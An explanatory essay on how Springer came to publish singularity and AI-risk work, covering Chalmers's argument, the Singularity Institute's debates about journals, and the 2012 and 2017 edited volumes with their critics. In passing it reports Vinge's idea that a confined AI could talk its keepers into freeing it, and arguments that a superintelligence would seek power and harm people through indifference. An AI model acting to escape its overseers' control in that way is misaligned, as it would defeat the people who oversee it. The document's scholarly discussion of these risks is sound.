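# Springer and the academic standing of singularity and AI-risk literature

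## Why did advocates of AI-risk arguments want academic publication?

The technological singularity is a supposed future break in human history caused by accelerating technology, usually through machines more intelligent than people. Around 2010, most discussion of it and of the dangers of such machines appeared in blogs, talks and reports from small institutes. Over the following years, the academic publisher Springer (Springer Science+Business Media until 2015, then part of Springer Nature) published a good deal of work on both subjects. It published two edited volumes in the Frontiers Collection, a series for non-specialists on open and sometimes controversial problems in science, and other pieces in its conference proceedings and philosophy journals.

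People who took the dangers of AI seriously hoped that academic publication would give the subject standing, so that scholars would review its claims, cite them, teach them and publish objections to them. A published claim may never gain that standing, though, and even one that scholars keep citing may be false.

### The argument and its early homes

The statistician I. J. Good set out the central idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of the cleverest person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention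 people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The risk argument starts from that proviso, because nothing in the explosion makes the machine docile. A superintelligence, meaning an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field, would pursue whatever goals it had. If those goals left out something people need, it could do them enormous harm without ill will. In *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, the computer scientist Amnon Eden (2016) stressed that careful versions of the argument rest on indifference rather than malevolence, and complained that critics kept attacking the plots of films instead. Eden had an interest in the matter as an editor of the first Springer volume.

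The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the idea its popular name, the singularity, and treated it more pessimistically. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 and counted human extinction among the possible results. He doubted that the obvious precautions would work. He argued that a confined machine that thought a million times faster than its keepers would have years of its own time to devise "helpful advice" that incidentally set it free. Strict built-in rules would make a machine less able than unrestricted ones, so competition would favour machines without such rules.

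Good's article came out in *Advances in Computers*, a series from Academic Press. Vinge's talk at a NASA-sponsored symposium was printed in a NASA conference report and the magazine *Whole Earth Review*. After 2000 much of the work on the risk argument moved to the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. Its researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote long reports for the institute's website and, later, hundreds of posts for the discussion site LessWrong. A few pieces did come out through academic publishers, including two chapters by Yudkowsky in an Oxford University Press book on global catastrophic risks.

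### What a blog post lacks

A published article has a fixed text that scholars can still look up by volume and page number in twenty years, whereas an online post can change or disappear. At least one reader outside the author's circle has usually checked the article for bad arguments and missing literature. Publication also makes it easier for other academics to take up the subject, since a junior philosopher who wants to write about superintelligence risks less by responding to a journal article than to a website.

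How much of this an author gets depends on the venue. A journal editor typically sends each submission to anonymous referees and can reject most of them. The editors of a multi-author book often invite the contributors, choose the reviewers themselves and want enough chapters to fill the book. Conference proceedings vary most. The leading computer science conferences can be as selective as good journals, while a philosophy meeting may choose its speakers from abstracts alone.

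### Chalmers opens a philosophy journal to the subject

David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, brought the argument to his own profession after speaking at the institute's 2009 Singularity Summit. His paper *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) ran to 59 pages in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, an Imprint Academic journal, not a Springer one. Chalmers observed that Good's article had gone largely unappreciated even though Good was an eminent academic. Academic publication alone had evidently not been enough. Later discussion had taken place mostly on internet forums, in popular books and at the institute's workshops, and Chalmers suspected that its speculative flavour put academics off. He tried to make the argument precise enough that an opponent would have to say which step was wrong.

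He wrote AI for machine intelligence of at least human level, AI+ for intelligence beyond the most intelligent human, and AI++ for intelligence at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. Unless a defeater intervenes, AI will exist within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades, again barring defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades, on the same condition.
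4. So, barring defeaters, AI++ will arrive within centuries.

Defeaters are things that stop intelligent systems from using their capacity to build other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to continue.

The AI researcher Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, called Chalmers's article the "first comprehensive philosophical analysis" of the singularity in a respected philosophy journal. Hutter was a sympathetic reader who agreed with nearly all of the article, but his description is accurate if its qualifications are kept. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already argued in *Futures*, a journal of future studies, that machines might well outsmart people within 50 years and that the prospect deserved serious attention. Bostrom (2003), in *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, also replied to five commentators there. Chalmers's article was longer and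 more systematic, and it was written for philosophers.

Chalmers's paper drew a much larger response. In *Introduction*, Uziel Awret (2012) recalled agreeing with Chalmers on a special issue at the closing party of a 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson. As guest editor, Awret then received enough invited and submitted commentaries to fill two issues. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers (2012) counted 26 contributions, with nine academic philosophers and eight AI researchers among the authors. By his rough sorting, four wholeheartedly supported the claim that a singularity is likely, about eleven were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and seven rejected it outright. He thought only three of the seven had engaged with his premises in detail.

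One of those three was the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who objected that a series of ever smaller improvements can approach a ceiling. If each generation of machines gains half as much as the one before (1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8), the total never passes 1. Chalmers replied that his definitions require every step to be at least some fixed positive amount δ, so n steps add up to at least nδ, which has no ceiling. This was the sort of exchange he had hoped for, although his reply answers only the arithmetic. He allowed that a critic could still question whether real machines could keep taking steps of that size.

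### The advocates argue among themselves

Advocates of the risk argument had a further motive, which Carl Shulman stated openly on LessWrong in 2010 when he passed on Eden's call for papers for a singularity track at a computing and philosophy conference in Munich. Shulman, who later joined the institute's staff, wrote that good papers could "legitimate and cultivate the field" and thereby reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, while poor ones could do the opposite. He added that the institute might help with selected authors' travel costs.

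Eden gave a different reason for running the Munich track and one in Barcelona the year before. He said he could not work out which arguments the critics of the singularity were attacking. Eden reported that none of the participants thought AI risks should be ignored, so the venue, though academic, contained very little opposition.

Luke Muehlhauser made the fullest case for journals in a LessWrong post of March 2011, written before he was even an intern at the Singularity Institute, as he later recalled in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* (Muehlhauser 2011). He complained that the institute had published nothing in an established peer-reviewed journal in ten years, and he gave five reasons to change that. He argued that donors would take the institute more seriously, since many of them know the difference between a conference paper and a journal article. Its views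 would look less cult-like. Short, well-referenced papers would spare its staff from answering the same elementary questions repeatedly. Able researchers who had never heard of Yudkowsky, or had no time for unreviewed work, might begin to contribute. Finally, publication would invite criticism, some of it valid. When he repeated the list in December, he left out this last reason.

Muehlhauser also explained how much rewriting this would take. In a 2004 report on what goals to give a superintelligent machine, Yudkowsky had imagined someone who wants a diamond and picks box A, although the diamond is in box B. He introduced the term "volition" for the sense in which that person wants box B. Philosophers had already written extensively about what people would want if fully informed, and a referee would expect the author to use their vocabulary. Yudkowsky had also used "extrapolation" both for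 correcting a mistake about means, as with the boxes, and for changing what a person ultimately wants. Philosophers distinguish the two, and Muehlhauser thought that failing to do so would keep the paper out of a journal. So he wanted academic writing partly as a check on the ideas themselves.

A month later Muehlhauser had moved to the Bay Area and changed his mind. Muehlhauser (2011), in *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals* (SIAI being the institute's initials at the time), gave four reasons. He wrote that web articles by Yudkowsky and Bostrom seemed to have had more readers and more effect than their journal articles, that journal articles took a lot of time, money and expertise, and that referees disliked novelty. He also thought it was easier to influence established academics by collaborating with them, as Shulman was doing. By December, when he was executive director,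 he had added publication delays of four months to two years to his list. The economist Robin Hanson experienced such a delay with his contribution to the Chalmers symposium. Hanson (2012), in *Hutter on Singularity*, noted that he had put his response online in July and received the printed issue only the following year.

Not all readers of the April post were persuaded. One replied that "revise and resubmit" letters improve papers, and that review stops authors from misdescribing rival positions or citing only what suits them. Another had found a doctoral dissertation from Rutgers, which has a leading philosophy department, that listed three inspirations: Mill's *On Liberty*, Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* and a report Yudkowsky had put on the web in 2001. A self-published text could evidently reach a good philosopher, though one dissertation is little evidence of how often that happened.

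Not every supporter judged the institute by its papers. In Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), a transcript of a telephone call, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell asked the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn which of the institute's papers or tools were likely to be useful. Tallinn knew little about its research and said he valued the institute mainly for pointing out the problem in the first place.

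In June 2012, a LessWrong contributor argued that papers are a terrible forum for discussing how to make advanced AI safe because they are slow, little read and biased towards conformity. Muehlhauser conceded much of this. He said that nearly all such discussion took place in conversation, on mailing lists and on forums, and that far more people read the institute's papers on its website than in the journals and books that published them. He still wanted papers because busy people use peer review as a filter, because prestige mattered to some of the people he hoped to reach, and because the format made him write more clearly and connect his claims to existing research. He also thought papers would show that the institute could do serious work. He remarked that he had not even thought of producing original research as a purpose.

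When his opponent asked who had come to the subject through papers, Muehlhauser named two people, both drawn in by an article of Bostrom's, and said he could not yet share the rest of his evidence. Those two examples are weak support for the argument that papers recruit people. His remark about original research is more relevant to judging the Springer books, because most of the institute's papers reworked material from posts and mailing lists, and the institute put preprints online months before the publishers' versions came out.

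### Counting the institute's papers

Muehlhauser also counted the peer-reviewed publications of the institute's research fellows and associates. He found five from 2000 to 2011 and announced eight for 2012. Springer published those that appeared in the book *Artificial General Intelligence*, the AGI-11 conference proceedings, the philosophy journal *Topoi* and the 2012 volume *Singularity Hypotheses*. Four other publishers released the rest.

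| Venue | Publisher | 2000–2011 | Announced for 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Artificial General Intelligence* (book) | Springer | 1 | – |
| AGI-11 proceedings | Springer | 2 | – |
| *Global Catastrophic Risks* (book) | Oxford University Press | 2 | – |
| *Singularity Hypotheses* (book) | Springer | – | 3 |
| *Topoi* (journal) | Springer | – | 1 |
| *Journal of Consciousness Studies* | Imprint Academic | – | 1 |
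| *International Journal of Machine Consciousness* | World Scientific | – | 2 |
| *Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence* (book) | Cambridge University Press | – | 1 |
| Total | | 5 | 8 |
| Springer's share | | 3 | 4 |

Springer was thus the largest single outlet in both periods, though the numbers were very small. Of its seven items, only the *Topoi* piece is a journal article. The others are book chapters and conference papers, which Muehlhauser had said donors could distinguish from real academic publications. But conferences were also a chance to recruit. According to notes from February 2011 on the website of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Yudkowsky would attend that year's AGI conference in the hope of finding people for a future research team.

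The 2012 figures were also a forecast, and publishers delayed some of the items. All three chapters for *Singularity Hypotheses* came out in 2013, and the Cambridge handbook came out in 2014. Eight items still appeared in 2012, though some were substitutes for those forecast. Springer again published four, the *Topoi* article and three papers in the next AGI proceedings, all by research associates. The institute's research fellows published four peer-reviewed papers that year, none with Springer.

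## What did Springer publish, and how was it selected?

The earliest Springer item in Muehlhauser's count is Yudkowsky's chapter in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin. The book brought together researchers who wanted to build a machine with general abilities, at a time when most AI research aimed at narrow tasks. Goertzel and Pennachin called this work artificial general intelligence (AGI) and said they wanted to fill a gap in the scientific literature. They were also the chief architects of the Novamente AI Engine, one of the projects the book covers.

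Some of their contributors also appear in the singularity volumes. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber wrote two chapters for Goertzel and Pennachin, one of them on programs that rewrite themselves, and Hutter wrote one on a mathematical approach to universal intelligence. Yudkowsky's chapter mostly concerns the organisation of a mind, in five levels from code up to deliberation. The Singularity Institute had put it online, with a 2002 copyright date, long before Springer released the collection in November 2006. The online version, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), was listed as forthcoming in *Real AI*, evidently an earlier title for the same collection.

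Springer began publishing the proceedings of the AGI conference in 2011. IOS Press had published the first set in 2008, according to the computer science bibliography dblp, and Atlantis Press, which has since become part of Springer Nature, published the 2009 *Proceedings of the 2nd Conference on Artificial General Intelligence*. The organisers of AGI-11 (2011) reported accepting 27 per cent of submissions as full papers and 52 per cent when posters were included. The proceedings, *Artificial General Intelligence*, edited by Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks (2011), give matching figures of 28 full papers and 26 short ones from 103 submissions. One of the accepted papers was Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value*, a six-page discussion of what a machine should be trying to achieve.

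Seven years later the conference was smaller and somewhat easier to get into. The 2018 volume of *Artificial General Intelligence* has 19 regular papers, 37 per cent of the 52 submissions, and 10 posters. An acceptance rate is a crude measure, because it depends on who submits as well as on how strict the reviewers are, but neither of the singularity volumes gives even that.

### The 2012 volume

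That volume grew out of Eden's two conference tracks. Eden worked at the University of Essex, and his calls for papers also list an affiliation with the Center for Inquiry, an American organisation that promotes scientific scepticism. His call for the Barcelona track, *Technological Singularity and Acceleration Studies* (2009), concentrated on the "Law of Accelerating Returns", Ray Kurzweil's claim that technological progress keeps speeding up. Kurzweil, an inventor, is the best-known popular advocate of the singularity. Eden also offered authors a chance to publish in a special issue of *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, an Elsevier journal, so Springer was not the only publisher he was considering.

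Eden's (2010) call for the Munich track had the same title, but he dropped Kurzweil's law from the list of topics and added "safe and unsafe artificial general intelligence". In his talk there, Eden (2010) asked five questions, beginning with what exactly the singularity hypothesis claims and whether any evidence could refute it.

Eden, Søraker and Moor then issued a call for essays, *The Singularity Hypothesis*, with abstracts due by 15 January 2011 and essays of around 7,000 words due by 30 September. They promised a "peer-reviewed" book without saying who the reviewers would be, and they hoped to notify authors on 30 February 2012, a date that does not exist. They also announced that the book would appear in Springer's Frontiers Collection, so Springer had apparently accepted the project before it could have seen a finished chapter.

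The editors invited contributors as well as issuing the open call. Eden later wrote that they had invited virtually every scientist and philosopher who had studied the subject, and their blog page *About the Volume* also mentions invited thinkers and peer-reviewed essays and commentaries. In the opening chapter, three of the editors and the philosopher David Pearce describe the volume as "the contributions received in response to this challenge". That wording may be loose, but it does not suggest that the editors turned many people away.

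The challenge was a list of fifteen questions, the first five from Eden's Munich talk. *Singularity Hypotheses* (edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues, 2012) said scientists could not take the idea seriously until someone had restated it as a "coherent and falsifiable conjecture", meaning a consistent claim that some possible observation could disprove. So it asked what, if anything, is accelerating and how to measure it. It also asked whether Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components on a chip, has the same status as the laws of thermodynamics, what conditions are necessary and sufficient for an intelligence explosion, and how finely a computer would have to copy a brain to reproduce a person's mind.

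These are good questions, but there are so many, and some are so broad, that almost any essay on the subject would answer one of them. Number fourteen, for example, covers the effects on ethics, politics, warfare, the arts and religion. The editors also had a test of relevance, which did not measure quality. A manuscript counted as being about the singularity if it dealt with both acceleration, the increasingly fast growth of some quantity, and discontinuity, a break in human history. By 2016 Eden had added superintelligence as a third element, explaining that the first version had taken it for granted.

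The book has four parts after the overview. In Part I, Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute argue that an intelligence explosion is likely. Schmidhuber argues the same in his own chapter, as do Richard Loosemore and Goertzel in theirs. The computer scientist Itamar Arel discusses how people might shape superintelligent machines to cooperate with us. Part II is about the goals such machines would have. Institute staff wrote two of its five chapters, one by Muehlhauser and Louie Helm and one by Yudkowsky. The others are by Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox, by the economist James Miller, and by Steve Omohundro, who proposes ways to give machines human-friendly goals. In total, institute staff wrote three of the nine chapters on artificial superintelligence, a large share for such a small organisation.

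Part III is about people who enhance themselves or move their minds into computers. Pearce and Randal Koene explore how that might happen, David Roden worries about how much of human morality would survive, and Dennis Bray doubts that copying the brain's wiring would be enough. The editors had warned contributors that anything longer than 15 pages would be hard to fit in, but Pearce's chapter is 38 pages long.

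Part IV belongs to the sceptics, and most of them attack an argument that the editors set out in their overview:

1. Technological progress has long been accelerating.
2. It will probably go on accelerating for at least several more decades.
3. If it does, it will transform our bodies, minds, societies and economies.
4. So such a transformation is likely.

The forecaster Theodore Modis rejects the second step, arguing that growth follows S-shaped curves that look exponential for a while and then flatten. Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti think the pace of change is already slowing. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot compares belief in the singularity to a religious movement that expects the end of an age, and Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello compare it to faith that doesn't rely on evidence. The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts that change is accelerating but denies that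 the next step will matter more than earlier ones in cosmic history. The remaining chapter is a 2009 report by Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who chaired a panel of the main American AI association. The panel was highly sceptical of an intelligence explosion and of any loss of human control.

Apart from that report, the sceptics mostly respond to Kurzweil. Muehlhauser and Salamon say at the start of their chapter that they assume neither that Moore's law will continue nor that AI research will speed up. A reader could accept everything Modis says about S-curves and still think Good's argument is sound.

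The printed responses were meant to provide the missing confrontation with critics. Eden recalled that a short rebuttal from a known critic followed each essay, but the contents pages list 21 responses to 17 of the 19 chapters. The chapters by Yampolskiy and Fox and by Roden have none.

| Part of the 2012 volume | Chapters | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| I. A Singularity of Artificial Superintelligence | 4 | 5 |
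| II. Concerns About Artificial Superintelligence | 5 | 4 |
| III. A Singularity of Posthuman Superintelligence | 4 | 3 |
| IV. Skepticism | 6 | 9 |
| Total | 19 | 21 |

The sceptics drew the most replies, several of them from the people they were criticising or those people's allies. Vinge answered three of their six chapters, Yudkowsky answered Plebe and Perconti, and Kurzweil answered Modis in about six pages. In the other direction, Hanson replied to Muehlhauser and Salamon and to Miller, and the philosopher Colin Allen replied to Yudkowsky and, with Wendell Wallach, to Omohundro. Contributors of other chapters wrote five of the 21 responses.

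Most responses fill only a page or two, and the chapter authors had no right of reply. In their response to Omohundro, Allen and Wallach call his chapter *Rationally-Shaped Artificial Intelligence*, the title also listed in the contents on co-editor Eric Steinhart's website, *The Singularity Hypothesis*. Springer printed it as *Rational Artificial Intelligence for the Greater Good*, so they were probably working from an earlier draft. Still, a reader who finishes an argument finds an objection on the next page, which few edited volumes offer.

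### The 2017 volume

Springer released the first volume in April 2013, and a call for the second went out on 18 May. *Call for Contributions, The Technological Singularity* (Eden, Callaghan and Miller, 2013) gave the new book the subtitle *A Pragmatic Perspective*. It invited authors from economics, business, history, politics and psychology to apply their theories to the first book's hypotheses, shifting the main question from whether the hypotheses were true to what would follow for humankind.

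Authors had four weeks to send an abstract and until 2 September to send 7,500 words. The editors hoped to publish in the last quarter of 2014. This time they specified that at least one editor and one specialist would review each submission.

Springer published *The Technological Singularity: Managing the Journey* in May 2017, about two and a half years late, with a new subtitle and a changed editorial team. The editors were now Victor Callaghan, Miller, Yampolskiy and Stuart Armstrong. Eden was no longer an editor, but Callaghan was also a computer scientist at Essex. Armstrong worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre in Oxford. Miller and Yampolskiy had both written for Part II of the first volume, which covered the dangers of superintelligence. By then, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had been on sale for nearly three years.

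It is shorter than the first volume, with 14 chapters in 261 pages compared with 20 in 441. A two-chapter survey by Kaj Sotala and Yampolskiy takes up more than a quarter of it. The survey's first chapter describes the risks of artificial general intelligence, and the second, much longer, sorts the proposed responses into three groups. The first group covers what society could do, from ignoring the problem to banning the technology. The second constrains a machine from outside, for instance by confining it, and the third builds safety into its design. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought many of the proposals had serious flaws. For the near term, they favoured further work on regulation, confinement, merging people with machines, and designs that are easier to control from outside. For the longer term, they preferred machines that learn human values or resemble human minds.

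The middle part also contains MIRI's technical research agenda, by Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein, on how to align machine intelligence with human interests. Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum apply risk analysis to the development of superintelligence. Andrew Majot and Yampolskiy discuss diminishing returns to self-improvement as a possible limit, and Kent Peacock discusses energy as another. The remaining chapters include one on whether anyone could patent the singularity and one that approaches it through psychoanalysis.

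Miller wrote the first of the two closing chapters and compiled the second, *Singularity Blog Insights*, from online writing. The printed contents list only Miller as its author. The Swiss bookseller Ex Libris, in its entry for Callaghan, Miller and colleagues' book, adds Yudkowsky, Armstrong, the psychiatrist Scott Siskind (better known as the blogger Scott Alexander) and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In 2012 the editors had hoped to move the subject away from the "sometimes wild speculations of the blogosphere". The 2017 sequel gave 16 pages to blog posts and reprinted Vinge's 1993 essay as an appendix. Such reprints are convenient for readers but add no new reviewed research.

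The second volume has no printed responses and no part for sceptics. The editors also wrote much more of it than of the first volume, where they wrote only the overview. Armstrong wrote the introduction, Yampolskiy co-wrote three chapters, and Miller was responsible for the last two, which makes six of the fourteen chapters. Under the rule in the 2013 call, another editor could have read each of these alongside the specialist, but would have been judging a colleague on the same project.

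### What the series vouched for

The editors of the Frontiers Collection say at the front of the 2012 volume that the series' books are "devoted to challenging and open problems at the forefront of modern science" and should be readable by scientifically literate people outside the field. The series is also meant to get scientists thinking about "important and perhaps controversial issues beyond their own speciality", so a disputed subject was no obstacle to publication. Eden and his colleagues had asked in their overview whether the singularity is an open problem in science, and had left the answer to their contributors. A casual reader could nevertheless take the book's place in the series as a sign that the question had already been settled.

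The series editors were not obviously equipped to judge chapters on AI. Four of the seven listed addresses in physics departments, and none listed one in computer science, so the volume's own editors and anyone they asked to review must have largely judged those chapters. The volume editors were qualified; those of the first book were a computer scientist and three philosophers.

Publication by Springer gave each chapter a fixed text and, in principle, an outside reader, but did not guarantee that its arguments were correct. On the copyright page, the publisher "makes no warranty, express or implied" about the contents, but this is standard legal wording in Springer's books, not a sign of special doubt.

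Springer was less reserved in its sales copy, where it called the essays in *Singularity Hypotheses* "authoritative" and said that they "go beyond speculation". In one of the endorsements on the same page, Hutter wrote that the singularity had finally become an acceptable topic of investigation. His claim is about academic standing, and publication in such a series can support it better than it can support Springer's claims. Even so, publication was an ambiguous sign of standing, because Springer sold the first e-book to libraries in its engineering package and the second in its religion and philosophy package.

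### Springer's journals

Several Springer journals published work on the same questions, and their procedures give outsiders more reason for confidence. *Minds and Machines*, a journal on the philosophy of AI, published Bostrom's article on the goals of superintelligent machines in 2012. Later that year it published a paper by Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom on how to control an AI that only answers questions. In 2014 it published Nazaretyan's review of the 2012 volume, *Singularity Hypotheses*. *Philosophical Studies*, a leading journal of analytic philosophy, published David Thorstad's critique of the singularity hypothesis in 2024 and has since gathered papers on AI safety into a collection. Springer also publishes *AI & Society* and the newer *AI and Ethics*, which cover the social and moral effects of AI more broadly.

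Eden and Miller had whole books on one topic to fill, so they had less freedom to reject papers than a journal editor, who can fill an issue with papers on other subjects. A specialist reviewer for a singularity volume was also likely to come from the small circle of people already writing about the subject, whereas a journal's referees may have no stake in whether it flourishes.

Selection for a journal is more like selection for an edited book when a guest editor runs the issue, because the guest editor also has a theme to cover and a set number of pages to fill. Bostrom's 2012 article appeared in a special issue on the theory and philosophy of AI that the philosopher Vincent Müller edited.

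## Were the volumes a mixture of rigorous and speculative work?

The chapters vary in rigor, but the careful ones do not all belong to one side of the debate, and some authors are careful on one page and wildly speculative a few pages later. A critic can object that Springer gave the same authority to chapters of unequal merit. A cautious survey of the evidence and a guess about the year 2700 are both cited as "Springer, 2012", and a reader cannot tell them apart from the citation alone.

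### Three claims about an intelligence explosion

Muehlhauser and Salamon gave the most direct statement of the Singularity Institute's case in *Singularity Hypotheses*, in a chapter called "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import". They make three claims:

1. There is a substantial chance that people will create human-level AI before 2100.
2. If they do, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow through an intelligence explosion.
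3. An uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would benefit them enormously.

For the first claim, they find fault with most of the usual ways of predicting AI. Experts' long-range forecasts are often little better than laypeople's, and faster hardware does not supply the missing software. They also offer a toy model in which someone has tossed a coin every year since the Dartmouth conference of 1956, an early landmark in AI research, with a fixed but unknown probability p of it coming up "AI". The chance of 56 years without AI is then (1 − p)^56, which is about 0.3 per cent if p is 10 per cent, but 57 per cent if p is 1 per cent. The long wait is therefore strong evidence against AI arriving next year, but it barely helps to distinguish an expected wait of 200 years from one of two million.

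Muehlhauser and Salamon then list things that might slow progress, such as the end of Moore's law or a collapse of society, and things that might speed it up, such as larger datasets and better algorithms. In 1997, the chess computer Deep Blue needed about 1.5 trillion instructions per second to play at the world champion's level. Six years later, the program Deep Junior needed a hundredth of that. They conclude only that nobody should be 90 per cent confident either that AI will arrive this century or that it won't. "This claim is not scientific", they write, because technological forecasting is not advanced enough, but they think it is reasonable. Their weakest evidence is Hutter's AIXI, which they count as a breakthrough. AIXI is a mathematical description of an ideal agent that no computer can run, and the workable approximations had got as far as playing noughts and crosses, a simple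 form of poker and Pac-Man.

The second claim rests on the advantages machines have over brains. A computer can fill a warehouse, so it can be far larger than a brain. Its signals can also travel faster than those in nerve fibres, which reach 75 metres per second at most, and an AI that has learned a skill can pass it on by copying itself. A machine with almost any goal would also have a reason to become more intelligent, since that would help it achieve the goal. Once machines were better than people at designing AI, Good's cycle of self-improvement could begin. These are good reasons to think that machines could far surpass people, but weaker reasons to expect an explosion, because they don't show how much each gain in intelligence would help with the next, and the authors decline to discuss how fast the process would be.

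For the third claim, they repeat the argument that a powerful machine could do great harm through indifference, and add that human values are very hard to specify. Much of the work they cite here is by Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Omohundro, who already shared the worry.

Robin Hanson's printed response largely passes over the first two claims. He argues that the danger has little to do with AI. In his view, human capacities have grown faster and faster, and values have changed faster with them, so people increasingly live alongside more powerful successors whose values they dislike. He quotes the authors' warning about machines with the word "descendants" inserted. He describes their remedy of holding back progress until designers can fix their successors' values as "value totalitarianism". He doubts that it would work and fears the concentration of power it would require, but accepts that it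 deserves consideration.

Muehlhauser and Salamon partly anticipated Hanson's argument. In a footnote on an earlier version of it, they point out that ordinary conflicts between generations do not risk human extinction. Hanson does not address that difference in his response, but the response is still a serious objection to their remedy, and a reader of their chapter alone would have missed it.

### Does growth level off?

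Modis's chapter in *Singularity Hypotheses*, "Why the Singularity Cannot Happen", starts from a standard piece of mathematics, the logistic function. Growth is proportional both to what has already grown and to the room that is left, which gives an S-shaped curve:

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

Here M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and a the steepness. When growth reaches 13 per cent of its ceiling, the exponential that matches the early part of the curve is about 15 per cent too high. Modis takes this as the point where nobody could still confuse the two. Only about a sevenfold increase then remains before the ceiling. He fits logistic curves to American oil production, the number of transistors on a chip and the world's population, and infers that the trends behind the singularity will flatten too.

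Kurzweil replies that he had made the same point about S-curves in his own book. He says that each technology levels off but another takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes and integrated circuits from separate transistors, so the amount of computing a dollar buys keeps growing exponentially. He considers Modis's figures on car accidents and AIDS irrelevant to that growth. He adds that software improves too. Computers became about 43 million times faster at one planning problem between 1988 and 2003, with processors contributing a factor of roughly 1,000 and algorithms a factor of roughly 43,000.

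Modis had addressed the first part of this in his chapter, where he argued that a series of S-curves fits inside a larger S-curve that also flattens. Kurzweil calls this irrelevant, but he accepts that physics sets a limit, which he puts trillions of times higher than present performance. So they disagree about where the limit is, and curve-fitting is a poor way to find a limit that is still far off. In a much shorter response, Vinge asks the better question of whether progress will reach superhuman intelligence before it stops. An S-curve would not prevent that if its limit is above the level needed.

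Modis accuses Kurzweil and his followers of "some sort of pseudo-science" that neglects careful data and estimates of uncertainty. Yet his own chapter becomes much more speculative as it goes on. He takes 302 dates from timelines of cosmic and human history and groups them into 28 milestones, from the big bang to the internet. He assumes all milestones are equally important and defines importance as the change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next one. Milestones that are close together therefore imply rapid change by definition. Modis admits that one of the timelines consists of his own guesses and that another source was a biology professor's class assignment.

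An exponential fitted to these data puts the next milestones in 2009 and 2015, with infinite change in the early 2020s. A logistic curve puts them in 2033 and 2078. Modis prefers the logistic because he saw no obvious new milestone by 2012. He also fits a curve on which the world's population approaches 1.75 trillion by 2700, with an uncertainty of up to 75 per cent, although he says that such a distant date suits fiction better than science. To his credit, he ends by wondering whether the milestones seem to crowd together only because people remember recent events better. One of his nearer forecasts, that internet use outside the United States and the European Union would pause at about a third of the population, proved wrong when use passed that level without pausing.

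### The charge of faith

Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello accuse believers in the singularity of fideism, believing something momentous with little or no evidence. They say a rationalist needs a valid argument whose premises are all at least probable, and an empiricist needs something close to direct perception. They examine a version of Chalmers's argument that human-level AI will come and lead by steps to superintelligence. The argument is valid, so whether a rationalist should accept it depends on whether its premises are probable.

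Their first reason for doubt is that human minds may process information in ways that no ordinary computer can. This shows at most that the premises are not certain, and few advocates had said they were. Their second reason is that a sharp toddler "makes a mockery" of any computer that tries to use language, and that no machine can solve programming problems as well as a mediocre novice. They concede that this "isn't much of an argument" for thinking the premises improbable. Finally, they complain that advocates never explain what a superhuman machine would have beyond greater speed.

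The charge fits someone who is sure that superintelligence will arrive within a century, but not Muehlhauser and Salamon, who claim only a significant chance. A person can take a risk seriously without believing that the event will happen. The three authors also leave out Chalmers's proviso about defeaters, but they acknowledge that their own argument "in no way implies" that the singularity won't happen.

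Vinge replies that pure rationalism is of little use outside mathematics. He says people who plan for an uncertain future consider several scenarios and watch for signs of which one is coming true. In response to the complaint about speed, he says that a machine that could pass for a person in conversation, but ran much faster than a person thinks, would already be a weak form of superhuman intelligence. He also suspects that the programming task was within reach of computers in 2012. In a second response, Michael Anissimov challenges the first reason, arguing that decades of cognitive science support treating the brain as a kind of computer. The two replies address most of the argument and appear in the same book, so readers can compare them with it.

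The 2017 chapter that approaches the singularity through psychoanalysis is harder to judge than a forecast, which can turn out wrong, or a deductive argument, which can have a false premise. No experiment or future event is likely to show whether an interpretation of the wishes and fears behind an idea is illuminating or far-fetched. A reviewer can check little more than whether such an essay is clear and well informed.

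### Reviews and endorsements

Peter McCluskey, a reader outside the project, described "papers of widely varying quality" in his *Book review* (2013) on an investment blog. Some chapters reminded him of cautious versions of LessWrong, while others seemed to come from a wholly foreign worldview. He spent most of the review on Loosemore and Goertzel, who doubt that slow experiments would hold back an intelligence explosion because companies complain about the shortage of researchers, not about the slowness of nature. McCluskey replied that companies have little reason to complain about nature, since complaining does not speed it up. He thought slow experiments were compatible with a thousandfold increase in intelligence over a century, but would be an important obstacle to one in days or weeks.

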